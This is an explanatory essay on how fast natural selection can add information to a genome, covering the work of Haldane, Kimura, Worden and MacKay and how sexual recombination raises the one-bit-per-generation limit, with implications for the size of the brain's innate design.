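# Speed limits on how much design information natural selection can accumulate

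## What does it mean for selection to add information to a genome?

Natural selection changes a species when some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. Since the early 1960s, some population geneticists have also described this process in terms of information theory. The DNA of a well-adapted species carries information about what works in its surroundings, and selection put that information there. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) treats selection as a transfer of information from the environment into the DNA sequence.

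If selection adds information, it makes sense to ask how fast. Several authors have answered that it adds very little, roughly one bit per generation, and some have gone on to draw a conclusion about brains. Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Selection adds at most a few bits of information to a species in each generation.
2. The species and its ancestors have had a finite number of generations.
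3. The brain gets only a share of the total, because selection also works on everything else in the body.
4. So the brain's innate design (what the genome contributes to its structure and learning rules, as distinct from what the animal learns) is small.
5. So general intelligence may have a short description.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives numbers for the first four steps. Animals have been evolving brains for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations by his estimate. If selection adds one bit per generation and a tenth of that information goes to the nervous system, the nervous system gains 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He takes this as an approximate upper limit on the design complexity of any animal brain. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, gives a looser limit in the blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.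 He calculated that all the meaningful DNA of a human must fit into 25 megabytes, and added in a comment that this must include the brain's core learning algorithms.

Each step could be wrong even if the others are right. The gain per generation might be far more than a few bits, and most of the technical dispute is about this. The number of generations looks safer, though Worden's figure implies an average generation of five years, and one-year generations would give five times as many. He chose the brain's one-tenth share for illustration rather than measuring it. Arithmetic alone does not establish the fourth step, because a few selected bits could still produce a complicated brain if development reuses the same instructions many times. The fifth step does not follow automatically from the fourth, because an adult's intelligence also depends on what the brain has learned, and a short description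 can still be very hard to find.

### A population of forty

An organism's genome is its complete DNA sequence, a string written in four chemical letters (the bases A, C, G and T). Suppose a population has forty simple organisms, each with one copy of the genome, and all forty have a C at a particular site. A copying error, or mutation, then gives one newborn a T there instead. C and T are now two alleles, or alternative versions, of the same piece of DNA. Suppose also that carriers of T leave 5% more offspring on average than carriers of C. This difference in reproductive success is selection, and it tends to make T more common.

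The 5% advantage guarantees very little. The one carrier may die young, and even after T has spread to several organisms, its share of the population rises and falls by chance from one generation to the next, which geneticists call drift. If T had no advantage, its chance of taking over would be one in forty, because each of the forty copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the later ones. With the 5% advantage, the standard approximation gives a chance of about one in ten, so T usually disappears even though it is the better letter. The site has reached fixation when every organism carries T.

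Suppose T is spreading in one family line while a useful G spreads at another site in a different line. If each offspring copies a single parent, the two lines compete, and usually one of the useful letters goes extinct. If each offspring has two parents, recombination gives it a reshuffled mixture of their genomes, and some offspring will inherit both letters.

Drift changes genomes without selection. Kimura (1991), in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, attributes the overwhelming majority of molecular evolution to the random fixation of mutations that don't affect fitness. On that view, the number of letters that differ between a species and its ancestor is a poor measure of how much selection has done. Any useful measure has to compare the genome with what mutation and drift would have produced without selection.

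### Storage capacity

A bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking one letter from four takes two bits, since the first halving leaves two letters and the second leaves one. Picking one possibility from 1,024 takes ten bits. More generally, singling out an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

*The complete sequence of a human genome*, published by the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium in 2022, presents a sequence of 3.055 billion base pairs. At two bits per base pair, that is about 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

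This number measures storage capacity, which depends only on the genome's length. A human genome with its letters randomly shuffled would be biologically useless but would still fill 750 megabytes. Selection could act on a genome of constant length for a billion years without changing its capacity.

Even where selection clearly acts, a site seldom uses its full two bits. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time. Three letters can store six bits, but specifying one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal takes only about 4.4. For example, all four triplets that begin with CT specify the amino acid leucine, so their third letter can vary without changing the protein. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite an estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, and they expect those regions to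 contain less than two bits per base pair for reasons like this.

### Measuring what selection has done

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines the amount of genetic information in an organism as the negative logarithm of the probability that its genetic constitution would have arisen by chance, so a less probable constitution contains more information. Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he placed 500 million years ago.

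Kimura's definition works neatly where selection settles a site completely. Much of the time selection only nudges the odds, and for that case Hledík and colleagues use a more general measure. Imagine running the evolution of one population many times over from the same starting point, with the same population size and mutation rates. Half of the runs include selection and half do not. Write ψ(u) for the probability of an outcome u with selection and φ(u) for its probability without. The selected information is then

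D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Information theorists call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it gauges how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each outcome, the ratio compares how likely selection makes it with how likely chance alone would make it. The logarithm turns the ratio into bits: an outcome that selection makes twice as likely scores plus one, and an outcome that it makes half as likely scores minus one. The sum averages these scores, weighted by how often each outcome occurs under selection. If selection makes no difference, the result is zero. Otherwise it is positive.

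Suppose selection fixes particular letters at n sites and ignores the rest of the genome, and that without selection all four letters would be equally likely at each site. Chance alone would produce the selected combination with probability 1/4ⁿ, while selection produces it every time, so the divergence is log₂(4ⁿ), or 2n bits. Ten such sites hold 20 bits, and chance would produce their letters about one time in a million. The other sites add nothing, however many there are, because their letters are as random with selection as without it.

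The equal odds are an assumption. If mutation alone would instead leave an A at a site 30% of the time and a G only 20% of the time, then fixing the A adds 1.7 bits and fixing the G adds 2.3. Selection adds less information when it fixes a base that mutation already favours.

Now take a site with two variants that would be equally likely without selection, and suppose that weak selection shifts the odds to 60:40. The divergence is

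0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 ≈ 0.03 bits.

A count of fixed sites would miss this small amount of information, but a thousand independent sites of this kind together hold about 29 bits, as much as fourteen or fifteen fully fixed letters. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depends on 1,000 two-variant sites, each under weak selection. The average site held only 0.088 bits, equivalent to odds of roughly 67:33, yet the trait as a whole held 88 bits. Many real inherited traits also depend on large numbers of sites with small effects.

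The measure ignores what the bits do. Twenty bits count the same in a gene for a liver enzyme as in one that guides the growth of neurons, so the brain's share needs a separate argument. The measure also doesn't give the number of DNA letters that play some part in a working organism. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, using the example of a program whose code arises largely at random, with a programmer choosing only K bits of it. Far more than K bits of the finished program may be doing something useful.

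### Populations, genotypes and phenotypes

Hledík and colleagues apply the same formula to three kinds of outcome. The first is the state of the whole population, meaning how common each type of genome is. The second is the genotype, the DNA sequence of an individual drawn at random from that population. The third is the phenotype, the individual's observable traits. The population state always contains at least as much selected information as the genotype, which contains at least as much as the phenotype.

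The first inequality holds because selection can change a population in ways that cannot be seen in a single genome. Suppose that without selection one run in eight ends with an even mixture of C and T, and the rest split equally between all-C and all-T populations. Then add selection for variety, strong enough that every run ends in the even mixture. This raises the probability of that outcome from 1/8 to 1, which is 3 bits of information at the level of the population. But a genome drawn at random has a T half the time with or without selection, so the genotype holds no selected information.

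The second inequality holds because the phenotype depends on the genotype by the same rules whether or not selection has acted. Those rules can reduce the difference that selection made to the DNA, but they can't enlarge it. The difference may shrink because two genotypes can produce overlapping traits, or because selection favoured a sequence for its effects on a trait other than the one under study.

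Hledík's doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024), gives figures for a case much like the population of forty above. One allele has a 5% advantage, mutation switches either allele to the other with probability 0.005 per generation, and the trait is a number scattered randomly around −1 for one allele and +1 for the other. After 20 generations, the selected information is 0.08 bits for the population, 0.02 for the genotype and 0.01 for the phenotype. After 500 generations, it is 0.8, 0.43 and 0.23. The genotype's 0.43 bits mean that a randomly drawn individual carries the better allele about 87% of the time. The phenotype holds only about half as much information because the scatter makes it hard to infer the allele from the trait.

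A brain is part of the phenotype, so by this ordering an upper bound on the selected information in a population is also an upper bound on the selected information in its members' brains. Hledík and colleagues therefore prove their bound, which grows with population size, at the population level. Worden measures phenotypic information, but a limit on that leaves open how much selected information the DNA might hold.

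### The rate of gain and the amount kept

Authors in this literature often conflate two limits. A speed limit is an upper bound on how much selected information a population can gain per generation. A maintenance ceiling is an upper bound on how much selected information the population can keep while new mutations erode what selection has built.

The two limits are easy to confuse because both have led to totals near 10⁸. Kimura's 10⁸ bits and the 100 million bits that Worden's reasoning allows for the whole body are each a rate multiplied by a length of time. Yudkowsky also opens with the speed limit, but he derives his 25 megabytes from the mutation rate. He puts the rate of copying errors at one per 10⁸ bases per generation, and argues that each harmful mutation must eventually lead to one death or one failure to reproduce. With about one bit of selection available per generation, a mammal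 species could then protect no more than about 10⁸ meaningful bases. At two bits each, that is 25 megabytes, regardless of the number of generations.

So the two totals respond to different facts. Double the time available and the total allowed by the speed limit doubles, while the maintenance ceiling stays where it was. Halve the mutation rate and Yudkowsky's ceiling doubles, while the speed limit doesn't move. (His calculation has a further problem. A simulation he wrote to check it did not give the expected result, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the figure.)

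Hledík and colleagues treat the two limits separately, and their simulations show why. When they switch on selection in a population that has evolved without it, selected information builds up and then levels off. After that, selection is as strong as before and fitter individuals still leave more offspring, but selection only offsets the damage from new mutations, so the rate of gain is zero.

The information in a species' genome can't exceed what selection has had time to add or what selection can maintain. Which limit is lower depends partly on how fast selection adds information. At one bit per generation, a population would need 100 million generations to gain 10⁸ bits, so the age of the lineage would matter a great deal. At a thousand bits per generation, it would need only 100,000 generations. After that, the size of the brain's innate design would depend on how much information selection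 could maintain, regardless of the lineage's age.

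## Where does the limit of one bit per generation come from?

The limit grew out of an older question about how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one gene variant with another. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane answered it in 1957 in *The Cost of Natural Selection*, which appears in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990). He began with livestock breeders, who find it hard to select for several qualities at once. This is partly because they can't cull even half of their cows in a generation, though perhaps only one cow in a hundred has all the qualities they want.

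Haldane thought wild species were in a similar position, and gave the peppered moth as an example. Soot had blackened the trees of industrial England, which made pale moths easy to spot, and birds could halve the proportion of conspicuous moths in a single day. He wrote that if ten other independently inherited traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived (one half to the tenth power), and the species would presumably have died out. It could well have survived ten such episodes in different centuries.

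### The cost of replacing one variant

Haldane counted selective deaths, meaning the deaths that would not have happened if every individual had survived as well as the best type. Failures to reproduce count in the same way. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, gives an example in which one organism in a population of 1,000 carries a useful variant, and organisms without it leave 1% fewer offspring. In the first generation, selection removes 1% of the other 999, or about ten organisms. By the time the variant has spread to the whole population, selection has removed about 6,900 organisms in total.

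If the disadvantage is 0.1%, selection removes about one organism in the first generation instead of ten, but the variant takes about ten times as long to spread, so total deaths are again about 6,900. Weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation, but over proportionately more generations.

The algebra is short. Write p for the frequency of the useful variant, q = 1 − p for the frequency of the old one, and k for the old variant's disadvantage. In each generation selection removes a fraction kq of the population. If k is small, q falls by about kq(1 − q) per generation. Adding up the deaths while q falls from its starting value q₀ to zero gives

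D = ∫ kq dt = ∫ dq/(1 − q) = ln(1/p₀),

where the second integral runs from 0 to q₀, p₀ is the useful variant's starting frequency, and D is the total number of selective deaths divided by the size of the population. The disadvantage k has cancelled out.

Haldane imagined a variant that had been slightly harmful, and therefore rare, until the environment changed in its favour. If it starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, D is 9.2. A starting frequency of one in 100 lowers D to 4.6, and one in a million raises it only to 13.8. The approximation fails when selection is drastic. If every carrier of the old variant dies at once, the replacement takes one generation and D is about 1.

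These figures apply to organisms with one copy of the genome. Most animals have two, so a rare variant is nearly always paired with a copy of the old one. If the variant has little effect in a single copy, its carriers die almost as often as everyone else, and many of the selective deaths do nothing to spread it. Haldane's formulas give a D of about 10 for a dominant variant, which has its full effect in a single copy, and about 20 for one that has half its effect in a single copy. For a recessive variant, which needs two copies to have any effect, D is about 100 even if it starts at a frequency of 1%. Haldane took 30 as a representative value of D.

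To calculate a speed limit from these deaths, Haldane also needed to know how many a species can withstand. If each replacement requires deaths totaling 30 times the population size, and the species completes one every n generations, selection lowers its fitness by a fraction of about 30/n when n is large. At one replacement every 43 generations, the species' reproductive capacity would be half what it could have been, which Haldane considered fairly intense selection. At one every 7.5 generations, it would be 2% of what it could have been, which he thought hardly compatible with survival. He judged that a 10% reduction in fitness was more typical, which gives his famous figure of one replacement every 300 generations.

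So the figure of 300 depends on a judgement about the usual intensity of selection. Haldane compared it with the fossil record. At that rate, two related species that differ at 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge, and one geologist had estimated that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve. Haldane called the agreement satisfactory, but nobody then knew how many genes separated two species, so the test was weak. He expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision". In 1977 the biologist P. J. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overstated the cost, but that it was still high enough to prevent complex organisms in changing environments from ever finishing adapting.

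### From deaths to bits

In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, Kimura (1960) connected Haldane's cost with information. The link is easiest to follow through a variant's share of the population, which grows each generation by a factor equal to its carriers' reproductive success divided by the population's average. If a variant starts at one in a thousand and ends up in every organism, its share has to grow a thousandfold, however many generations that takes.

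Genetic load is the amount by which a population's average fitness falls below that of its fittest type. On a logarithmic scale, the load L in one generation is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Because the growth factors multiply to 1/p₀, the loads from all the generations add up to ln(1/p₀), which is Haldane's cost.

The same event has a value in bits. As in the population of forty, a variant's chance of taking over without selection equals its starting frequency. By Kimura's definition of genetic information, its fixation is therefore worth log₂(1/p₀) bits: 5.3 bits from a start of one in forty, and about 10 from one in a thousand. The cost and the information are then the same quantity in different units, and the rate of gain is

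H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation.

One bit per generation corresponds to a load of ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the load when the fittest type leaves twice as many offspring as the average, for example in a population that doubles each generation and then loses the less fit half. The physicist David MacKay, who later argued that sexual populations can accumulate information much faster, interpreted Kimura's limit this way.

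Kimura's own estimate was lower. He assumed that mutation rates and the dominance of harmful mutations evolve to minimise the total load from harmful mutations and the replacement of old variants by new ones. Using Haldane's rate of one replacement per 300 generations and an estimate of the damage from inbreeding, he calculated a load of 0.199 from replacements. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation. The result therefore depends on Haldane's judgement about the intensity of selection, though the mutation rate predicted by the calculation agreed fairly well with observations of fruit flies.

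At 0.29 bits per generation, it takes about 350 million generations to gain the 10⁸ bits that Kimura credited to animals since the start of the Cambrian. Over 500 million years, generations would last about a year and a half, though Kimura gave the total only to the nearest power of ten, so one-year generations would also fit. Worden got 10⁸ bits for the whole body using a rate more than three times as high and generations more than three times as long, and the two totals agree partly because these differences cancel. Kimura also noted that the physicist Walter Elsasser had estimated the information content of the human organism at between 10⁷ and 10⁹ bits.

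The rate of 1.44 bits per unit of load is also favourable. It holds for organisms with one copy of the genome and for fully dominant variants. Haldane's representative replacement involves a total load of 30 units, but fixing the variant yields only 14.3 bits if it starts at a frequency of one in 20,000, as he assumed for dominant and partly dominant variants. At one replacement every 300 generations, selection gains about 0.05 bits per generation, a sixth of Kimura's figure.

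De Vladar and Barton say that the equality between Haldane's cost and the information gained applies very generally to asexual populations but fails with recombination. Researchers are still studying the cost of gaining information through selection, as McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022) did in *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*.

### Worden's bound

Kimura's formula does not determine how large the load can get. Worden proposed an answer in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 1995, and restated in 2022 that if each pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

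The reasoning is simplest without sex or mutation. In a population of stable size, each pair has N offspring, of which two survive to breed on average. Even if every offspring of the favoured type survives, that type's share of the population can grow by at most a factor of N/2 in one generation. If each pair has 16 offspring, the share can grow at most eightfold, which is three doublings, so the limit is 3 bits. Yudkowsky took up this case in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. The gain reaches 3 bits only if all fourteen deaths are due to selection rather than chance.

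Kimura's formula gives the same answer, because a type that leaves eight times the average creates a load of ln 8. The figures in this literature differ mainly in how much selection each author allows:

| Assumption | Fittest type's offspring, relative to the average | Load | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 2% advantage | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Haldane's typical intensity | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
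| Kimura's estimate | 1.22 | 0.199 | 0.29 |
| Four offspring per pair, two survive | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sixteen offspring per pair, two survive | 8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| A million eggs per pair, two survive | 500,000 | 13.1 | 19 |

(The table uses the favourable exchange rate throughout, which is why Haldane's intensity gives 0.14 bits here.)

As the last row shows, the limit rises only slowly as fertility increases. The software developer Tim Tyler objects in *No Speed Limit For Evolution* that some organisms undergo enormous selection, and that selection among sperm can change gene frequencies without any animal dying. Both points are fair, and they weaken any claim that one bit is a universal limit. But 19 bits is small compared with the billions that a genome can store, and most fish eggs die for reasons that have little to do with their genes. Selection among sperm works only on differences that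 affect the sperm, so it is unclear how much it could contribute to the design of a brain.

Worden's bound also uses its own measure, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype. It describes how closely the members of a population cluster around particular values of their observable traits. For a trait with M possible values, where a fraction pᵢ of the population has value i, the measure is

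G = log₂ M + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is zero if the population is spread evenly over all the values, and log₂ M if every member has the same one. In Worden's first example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. In his second, a species whose adults weigh 50 ± 5 kilograms has one more bit than a species whose adults weigh 50 ± 10, because the range of likely weights is half as wide. The full measure adds up such contributions over every organ and behaviour that biologists can measure. According to the 1995 abstract, the total can typically grow by a few bits per generation, and any one part of the phenotype typically gains only a small fraction of a bit.

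Worden's limit applies to how fast a population's traits can become uniform, because G measures uniformity rather than selected information. If every member of a small population ends up with blue eyes through drift, G rises by one bit without any selection. If selection doubles the average weight of a species but leaves the spread around it the same, G does not rise.

Worden allows that a species can break the limit for a short time. For example, if a single gene switched off eye development in moles while the other genes for building eyes remained intact, a later change to that gene could bring back eyes, with all their design information, within a few generations. He therefore applies the limit only to long-term averages, assuming that most evolution is innovation rather than rediscovery.

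### A trait worth forty bits

Worden illustrates how slow he expects evolution to be by imagining a complex innovation, such as an organ that lets a fish detect electric fields. The innovation takes 40 bits to specify and increases fitness by 20%. The chance that an individual has all 40 bits by luck is about one in 10¹², so in practice the innovation never appears all at once. He therefore divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each increasing fitness by 2%.

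By chance, one individual in 16 has the 4 bits that the first stage needs. Worden calculates that if their share grows by 2% per generation, they make up half of the population after about 130 generations, and then the second stage can begin. Over ten stages, the species gains 40 bits in about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation. This leaves out the time spent waiting for useful variants to appear, which would slow the process further.

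The result depends almost entirely on the 2% advantage, which limits the gain to at most log₂ 1.02, or about 0.03, bits per generation. If each stage gave a 20% advantage, the limit would be 0.26 bits per generation and the trait would take roughly 150 generations. The other important assumption is that the stages come one after another. If all ten could spread through the population at the same time, each with its 2% advantage, they would all reach the halfway point in about 130 generations.

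Worden says he can think of no mechanism by which sex would greatly speed this up. He divides an innovation into two phases. In the first, the new type appears in a small part of the population, and in the second, it spreads through the rest. Sex might speed up the first phase by bringing useful variants together. But the length of the second phase, he argues, depends only on the size of the advantage and on simple arithmetic. This is correct for one variant, but recombination might affect how many variants can be in their second phase at once.

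Worden calls the two-phase argument "not a rigorous argument" and adds that others might find flaws in it. He spent most of the 1995 paper trying to show that the bound still holds with sexual reproduction and in finite, uneven populations, so Tyler is wrong to say that Worden neglects recombination. But Worden concedes that the mathematics there was not rigorous either, and that some complication he overlooked might invalidate the result. He expected any such effect to be small compared with the factors that slow evolution, above all the time it takes to discover useful innovations.

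### Many variants at once

Haldane's sum, Kimura's formula and the forty-bit example all treat a population as deterministic, with a useful variant growing by the same factor in every generation until it takes over. In a real population, drift eliminates most useful new variants, and the selective deaths that occurred as they spread then add no lasting information.

A second shared assumption, that one death cannot contribute to many gene replacements, has caused more trouble. Haldane considered whether one could, but doubted it. In a population of a trillion bacteria where three useful variants each have a frequency of one in 10,000, about one bacterium will carry all three. Selecting its descendants might be quicker than selecting the variants one at a time. But the combination starts at a frequency of one in 10¹², so the number of selective deaths required is ln 10¹² times the population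 size, exactly three times the number for a single variant.

Nelson reports a similar argument from the biologist George Williams. Suppose that useful variants are spreading at 10,000 sites, that each inferior version reduces fitness by 1%, and that an average individual has the inferior version at 1,000 sites. The average individual's fitness is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, of the fitness of an individual with the better version at every site. If the average individual leaves one offspring, one with the better version everywhere would have to leave more than 23,000, which no mammal could do.

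But the population will not contain a perfect individual. If each site has a one-in-ten chance of carrying the inferior version, independently of the others, the probability that an individual has no inferior versions is about one in 10⁴⁵⁸. Roughly 95% of the population will have between 940 and 1,060 of them. An individual with 940 is 1.8 times as fit as one with 1,000, and a mammal can easily leave 1.8 times as many offspring as its neighbours. The impossible figure appears only because the load is measured against a type that the population never contains. This argument depends on the sites varying independently, which recombination helps to bring about. Haldane's bacteria reproduce without recombination, so the combination of all three variants has to spread as a unit.

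Maynard Smith made a similar objection to Haldane. According to Nelson, Maynard Smith calculated that selection could act on at least 25,000 sites at once if the half of the population with the fewest useful variants died in each generation. Nelson answers that real populations have finite genomes and leave finite numbers of offspring. That is true, but a population that loses half of its members in each generation needs only four offspring per pair to replace them, and Worden's formula gives a limit of one bit for that same fertility.

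## How does sexual recombination raise the limit?

The physicist David MacKay analyzed the case Maynard Smith and Worden disagree about, in which each pair has four offspring and the less fit half die. He published the results in a 1999 preprint, *Rate of Information Acquisition by a Species subjected to Natural Selection*, and again in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). He found that the population gains about one bit per generation if offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, much as Kimura and Worden thought, but on the order of √G bits if the differences come from recombination, where G is the number of sites in the genome.

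Worden points out that, with recombination, selection can add up to 10,000 bits per generation instead of one to a genome with 10⁸ sites. This contradicts *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where Yudkowsky wrote that, from what others had told him, the one-bit limit also holds for sexual species.

### MacKay's model

Each organism in the model has one copy of a genome with G sites, and each site is in a good state (1) or a bad state (0). An organism's fitness is its number of good bits. This is additive fitness: each site contributes independently, and the contributions sum. (Worden's main objection to the model is that real genes don't combine this way.)

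In the asexual version, each organism has two children, and each site in a child flips with a small probability m. In the sexual version, the organisms pair off at random, each pair has four children, and each child inherits each site from either parent with equal probability. Both versions double the population. Truncation selection, in which only individuals above a fitness cut-off reproduce, then halves it by keeping the fitter half of the children as the next parents.

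We write f for the average fraction of sites in the good state. A population with random genomes has f = 1/2, and a perfect one has f = 1.

### Why mutation alone is slow

Suppose that 75% of the sites are already good. A random flip then hits a good site three times out of four, so each flip loses half a good bit on average. But flips also make the children differ from one another, and selection can act on those differences. If each child has x flips on average, the flips produce a standard deviation of about √x in the number of good bits. MacKay calculated that selection raises the average by about this amount per generation, once the differences left over from earlier generations are included. The net gain is therefore √x − x/2 good bits per generation.

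With one flip per child, selection adds one good bit and mutation removes half of one, for a net gain of half a good bit. With four flips, selection adds two and mutation removes two. With nine, selection adds three and mutation removes four and a half, so the population gets worse. The best possible gain is half a good bit per generation, regardless of genome length.

More generally, the maximum gain is 1/(8δ) good bits per generation, where δ = f − 1/2. A population with nearly random genomes can briefly do much better than this example, because almost half of all flips are improvements. The limit falls to one good bit per generation when 62.5% of the sites are good, and to a quarter of a good bit as the population nears perfection.

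MacKay then converted good bits into information. A random genome already has half of its sites right by chance, so perfecting it adds only G/2 good bits but determines all G sites, which amounts to G bits of information. Each added good bit therefore corresponds to about two bits of information, averaged over the whole process. Mutation and selection add about one bit per generation when 75% of sites are right, and about half a bit near perfection. MacKay estimated that an asexual population needs about 2G generations to perfect its genomes, or 200 million generations for 10⁸ sites.

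### What reshuffling changes

Recombination makes siblings differ without making them worse on average. In a population where 75% of 10⁸ sites are good, two unrelated parents differ at about 37.5 million sites, and each child randomly inherits one parent's version at each of them. The children have as many good bits as their parents on average, but the number varies between siblings with a standard deviation of about 3,000. Mutation would have to flip more than nine million sites in each child to produce as much variation, causing an average net loss of more than 4.5 million good bits per child.

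A reader named Jeff made the same point in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). A child's expected fitness equals the average of its parents' fitness, however fit they are, whereas mutation does more harm as the genome improves. A sexual population can therefore search quickly even with a very low mutation rate, because it needs mutation mainly to keep variation from running out.

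If the sites vary independently and all have the same fraction f of good bits, the standard deviation in the number of good bits is √(f(1 − f)G). The top half of a bell curve lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on average, so each round of selection should raise the average by about that much. The long-run gain is slightly smaller, because the survivors are more alike than a random group would be and their children inherit some of that similarity. Writing F for the average number of good bits, MacKay's equation is

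dF/dt = η√(f(1 − f)G), with η = √(2/(π + 2)) ≈ 0.62,

where t is time in generations. For a population that starts with random genomes, the solution is

f(t) = ½[1 + sin(ηt/√G)].

The sine reaches its maximum after about 2.5√G generations, when every site is good. For G = 10⁸ sites, this takes about 25,000 generations, compared with 200 million by mutation alone.

MacKay checked the equation by simulating 1,000 organisms with 1,000 sites each. The equation predicts that they will reach perfection after about 80 generations, and the simulation closely matched the predicted curve. According to Worden, who rejects the model, MacKay also found the fast rate when he tried finite populations and made some parts of the genome more likely to be reshuffled than others. In *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, Andrews and Salzberg generalised MacKay's models to study genetic algorithms, which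 are computer programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution.

In *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, Potter (2026) uses small simulations of the same kind to explain the idea to general readers. In his asexual version, 100 creatures each have 200 genes, each gene has a 0.2% chance of flipping, and the best 100 of 200 children survive. The share of good genes rises steadily, but once the creatures are better than average, more and more mutations are harmful. Potter describes sex as a form of modularity that lets useful variants spread faster. MacKay's formulas predict that a population of this size will approach perfection in roughly 250 generations without sex and about 36 with it.

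### How large the population must be, and how much mutation it can stand

The fast rate requires a large enough population. In a small one, some bad bits happen to be in the genomes of the most successful organisms and spread along with the good ones. Once every organism has the bad version of a site, recombination can't bring the good version back. In MacKay's simulations, the equation fit poorly only when the population size N was smaller than about √G, which is 10,000 organisms for a genome with G = 10⁸ sites.

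He also argued that a much smaller population couldn't keep up, because selection in one generation only decides which of the 2N children will breed, and recording that decision takes at most 2N bits. By his measure, a population of 100 therefore can't acquire more than 200 bits per generation, however long its genome. The computer scientists Baum, Boneh and Garrett had calculated in 1995 that a similar model needs about √G(log G)² organisms to make it unlikely that any bad bit takes over. With natural logarithms, that is about 3 million for 10⁸ sites.

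The two kinds of population also differ in how much mutation they can tolerate. Without sex, the population can keep improving only if the mutation rate per site is below about

m < 1/(G(2δ)²),

which for f = 75% is four mutations per genome, the break-even point in the example above. With sex, MacKay's condition is

m < η√(f(1 − f)/G),

which for 10⁸ sites allows about 2,700 mutations per genome. He considered whether an asexual species could escape its limit by having more offspring. But the chance that a child has no mutations falls exponentially with the average number, so with ten mutations per genome a mother would need about 22,000 offspring to expect one perfect copy of herself.

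### Good bits are not selected information

Yudkowsky wasn't convinced by the gain of thousands of good bits per generation, which seems to refute the one-bit limit. In the 2008 comments, he said that anyone who wanted to solve the problem had to distinguish between "1s gained in a bitstring" and "negentropy gained in allele frequencies". Negentropy is the amount by which a distribution is less random than it could be. When both states of a site are equally likely without selection, the negentropy in the allele frequencies is the same as selected information.

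Recombination raises the limit substantially. In a population with random genomes of 10⁸ sites, the average organism has 50 million good bits, with a standard deviation of √(10⁸/4) = 5,000. The fitter half have, on average, about 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 more good bits than the population mean, and so do their children. Because this gain is spread over 10⁸ sites, it raises the frequency of the good state at each site from 0.5 to only 0.50004.

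If the sites are independent, the selected information (the divergence from a population without selection) is

D = G[1 − h(f)], where h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f),

and for frequencies close to one half this is approximately

D ≈ (2/ln 2) G (f − ½)².

With these numbers, the divergence is 2.885 × 10⁸ × (0.00004)², or about 0.46 bits. So the first generation adds 4,000 good bits but less than half a bit of selected information. A longer genome doesn't increase the divergence. With a hundred times as many sites, selection adds ten times as many good bits, but the shift at each site is ten times smaller, so the divergence is still 0.46 bits.

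Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* gives the same formula, along with a thought experiment that makes the small answer easier to accept. Alice, a geneticist, is in prison and can communicate with her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She encodes her message in her choice of which flies to breed, then releases the last generation. Bob catches a single fly, sequences its genome and tries to infer what she was selecting for. Watkins restricts Bob to one fly because the instructions for building an organism must be present in each member of the species.

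Suppose Alice's message is a string of 10⁸ bits, and she breeds for one generation from the half of her flies that match it best. Each site in Bob's fly then matches the message with probability 0.50004. The fly has 4,000 more matches than expected by chance, but Bob can't tell which sites match. If he reads the message from the fly's genome, nearly half of his guesses will be wrong, and the whole genome gives him about half a bit of information about the message.

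But if Alice keeps going for a thousand generations, Bob learns a great deal. The divergence grows with the square of the shift in frequency, so doubling the shift quadruples the information. In MacKay's equation, the shift grows almost in proportion to time for the first several thousand generations. After t generations, the selected information is therefore approximately

D ≈ η²t²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28t² bits.

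The table follows a population with 10⁸ sites from a random start. The figures for good bits come from MacKay's model, with a small correction for the first few generations, when siblings vary more than they do later.

| Generation | Good bits gained | Information by MacKay's measure | Selected information (bits) | Selected information per generation, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 11,500 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
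| 10 | 32,000 | 93,000 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 | 313,000 | 900,000 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 million | 8.7 million | 280,000 | 280 |
| 8,400 | 25 million | 58 million | 19 million | 2,200 |
| 25,200 | 50 million | 100 million | 100 million | 4,000 |

The average gain passes one bit per generation in the third generation and reaches hundreds of bits per generation within a thousand generations. So Yudkowsky was right that a count of good bits doesn't measure information and greatly exaggerates the early gains. But the correction doesn't restore the one-bit limit. Over the full period, selection still adds 10⁸ bits in about 25,000 generations, an average of 0.4√G per generation. Genome length determines how long the gains can keep accelerating but has almost no effect on how fast they begin.

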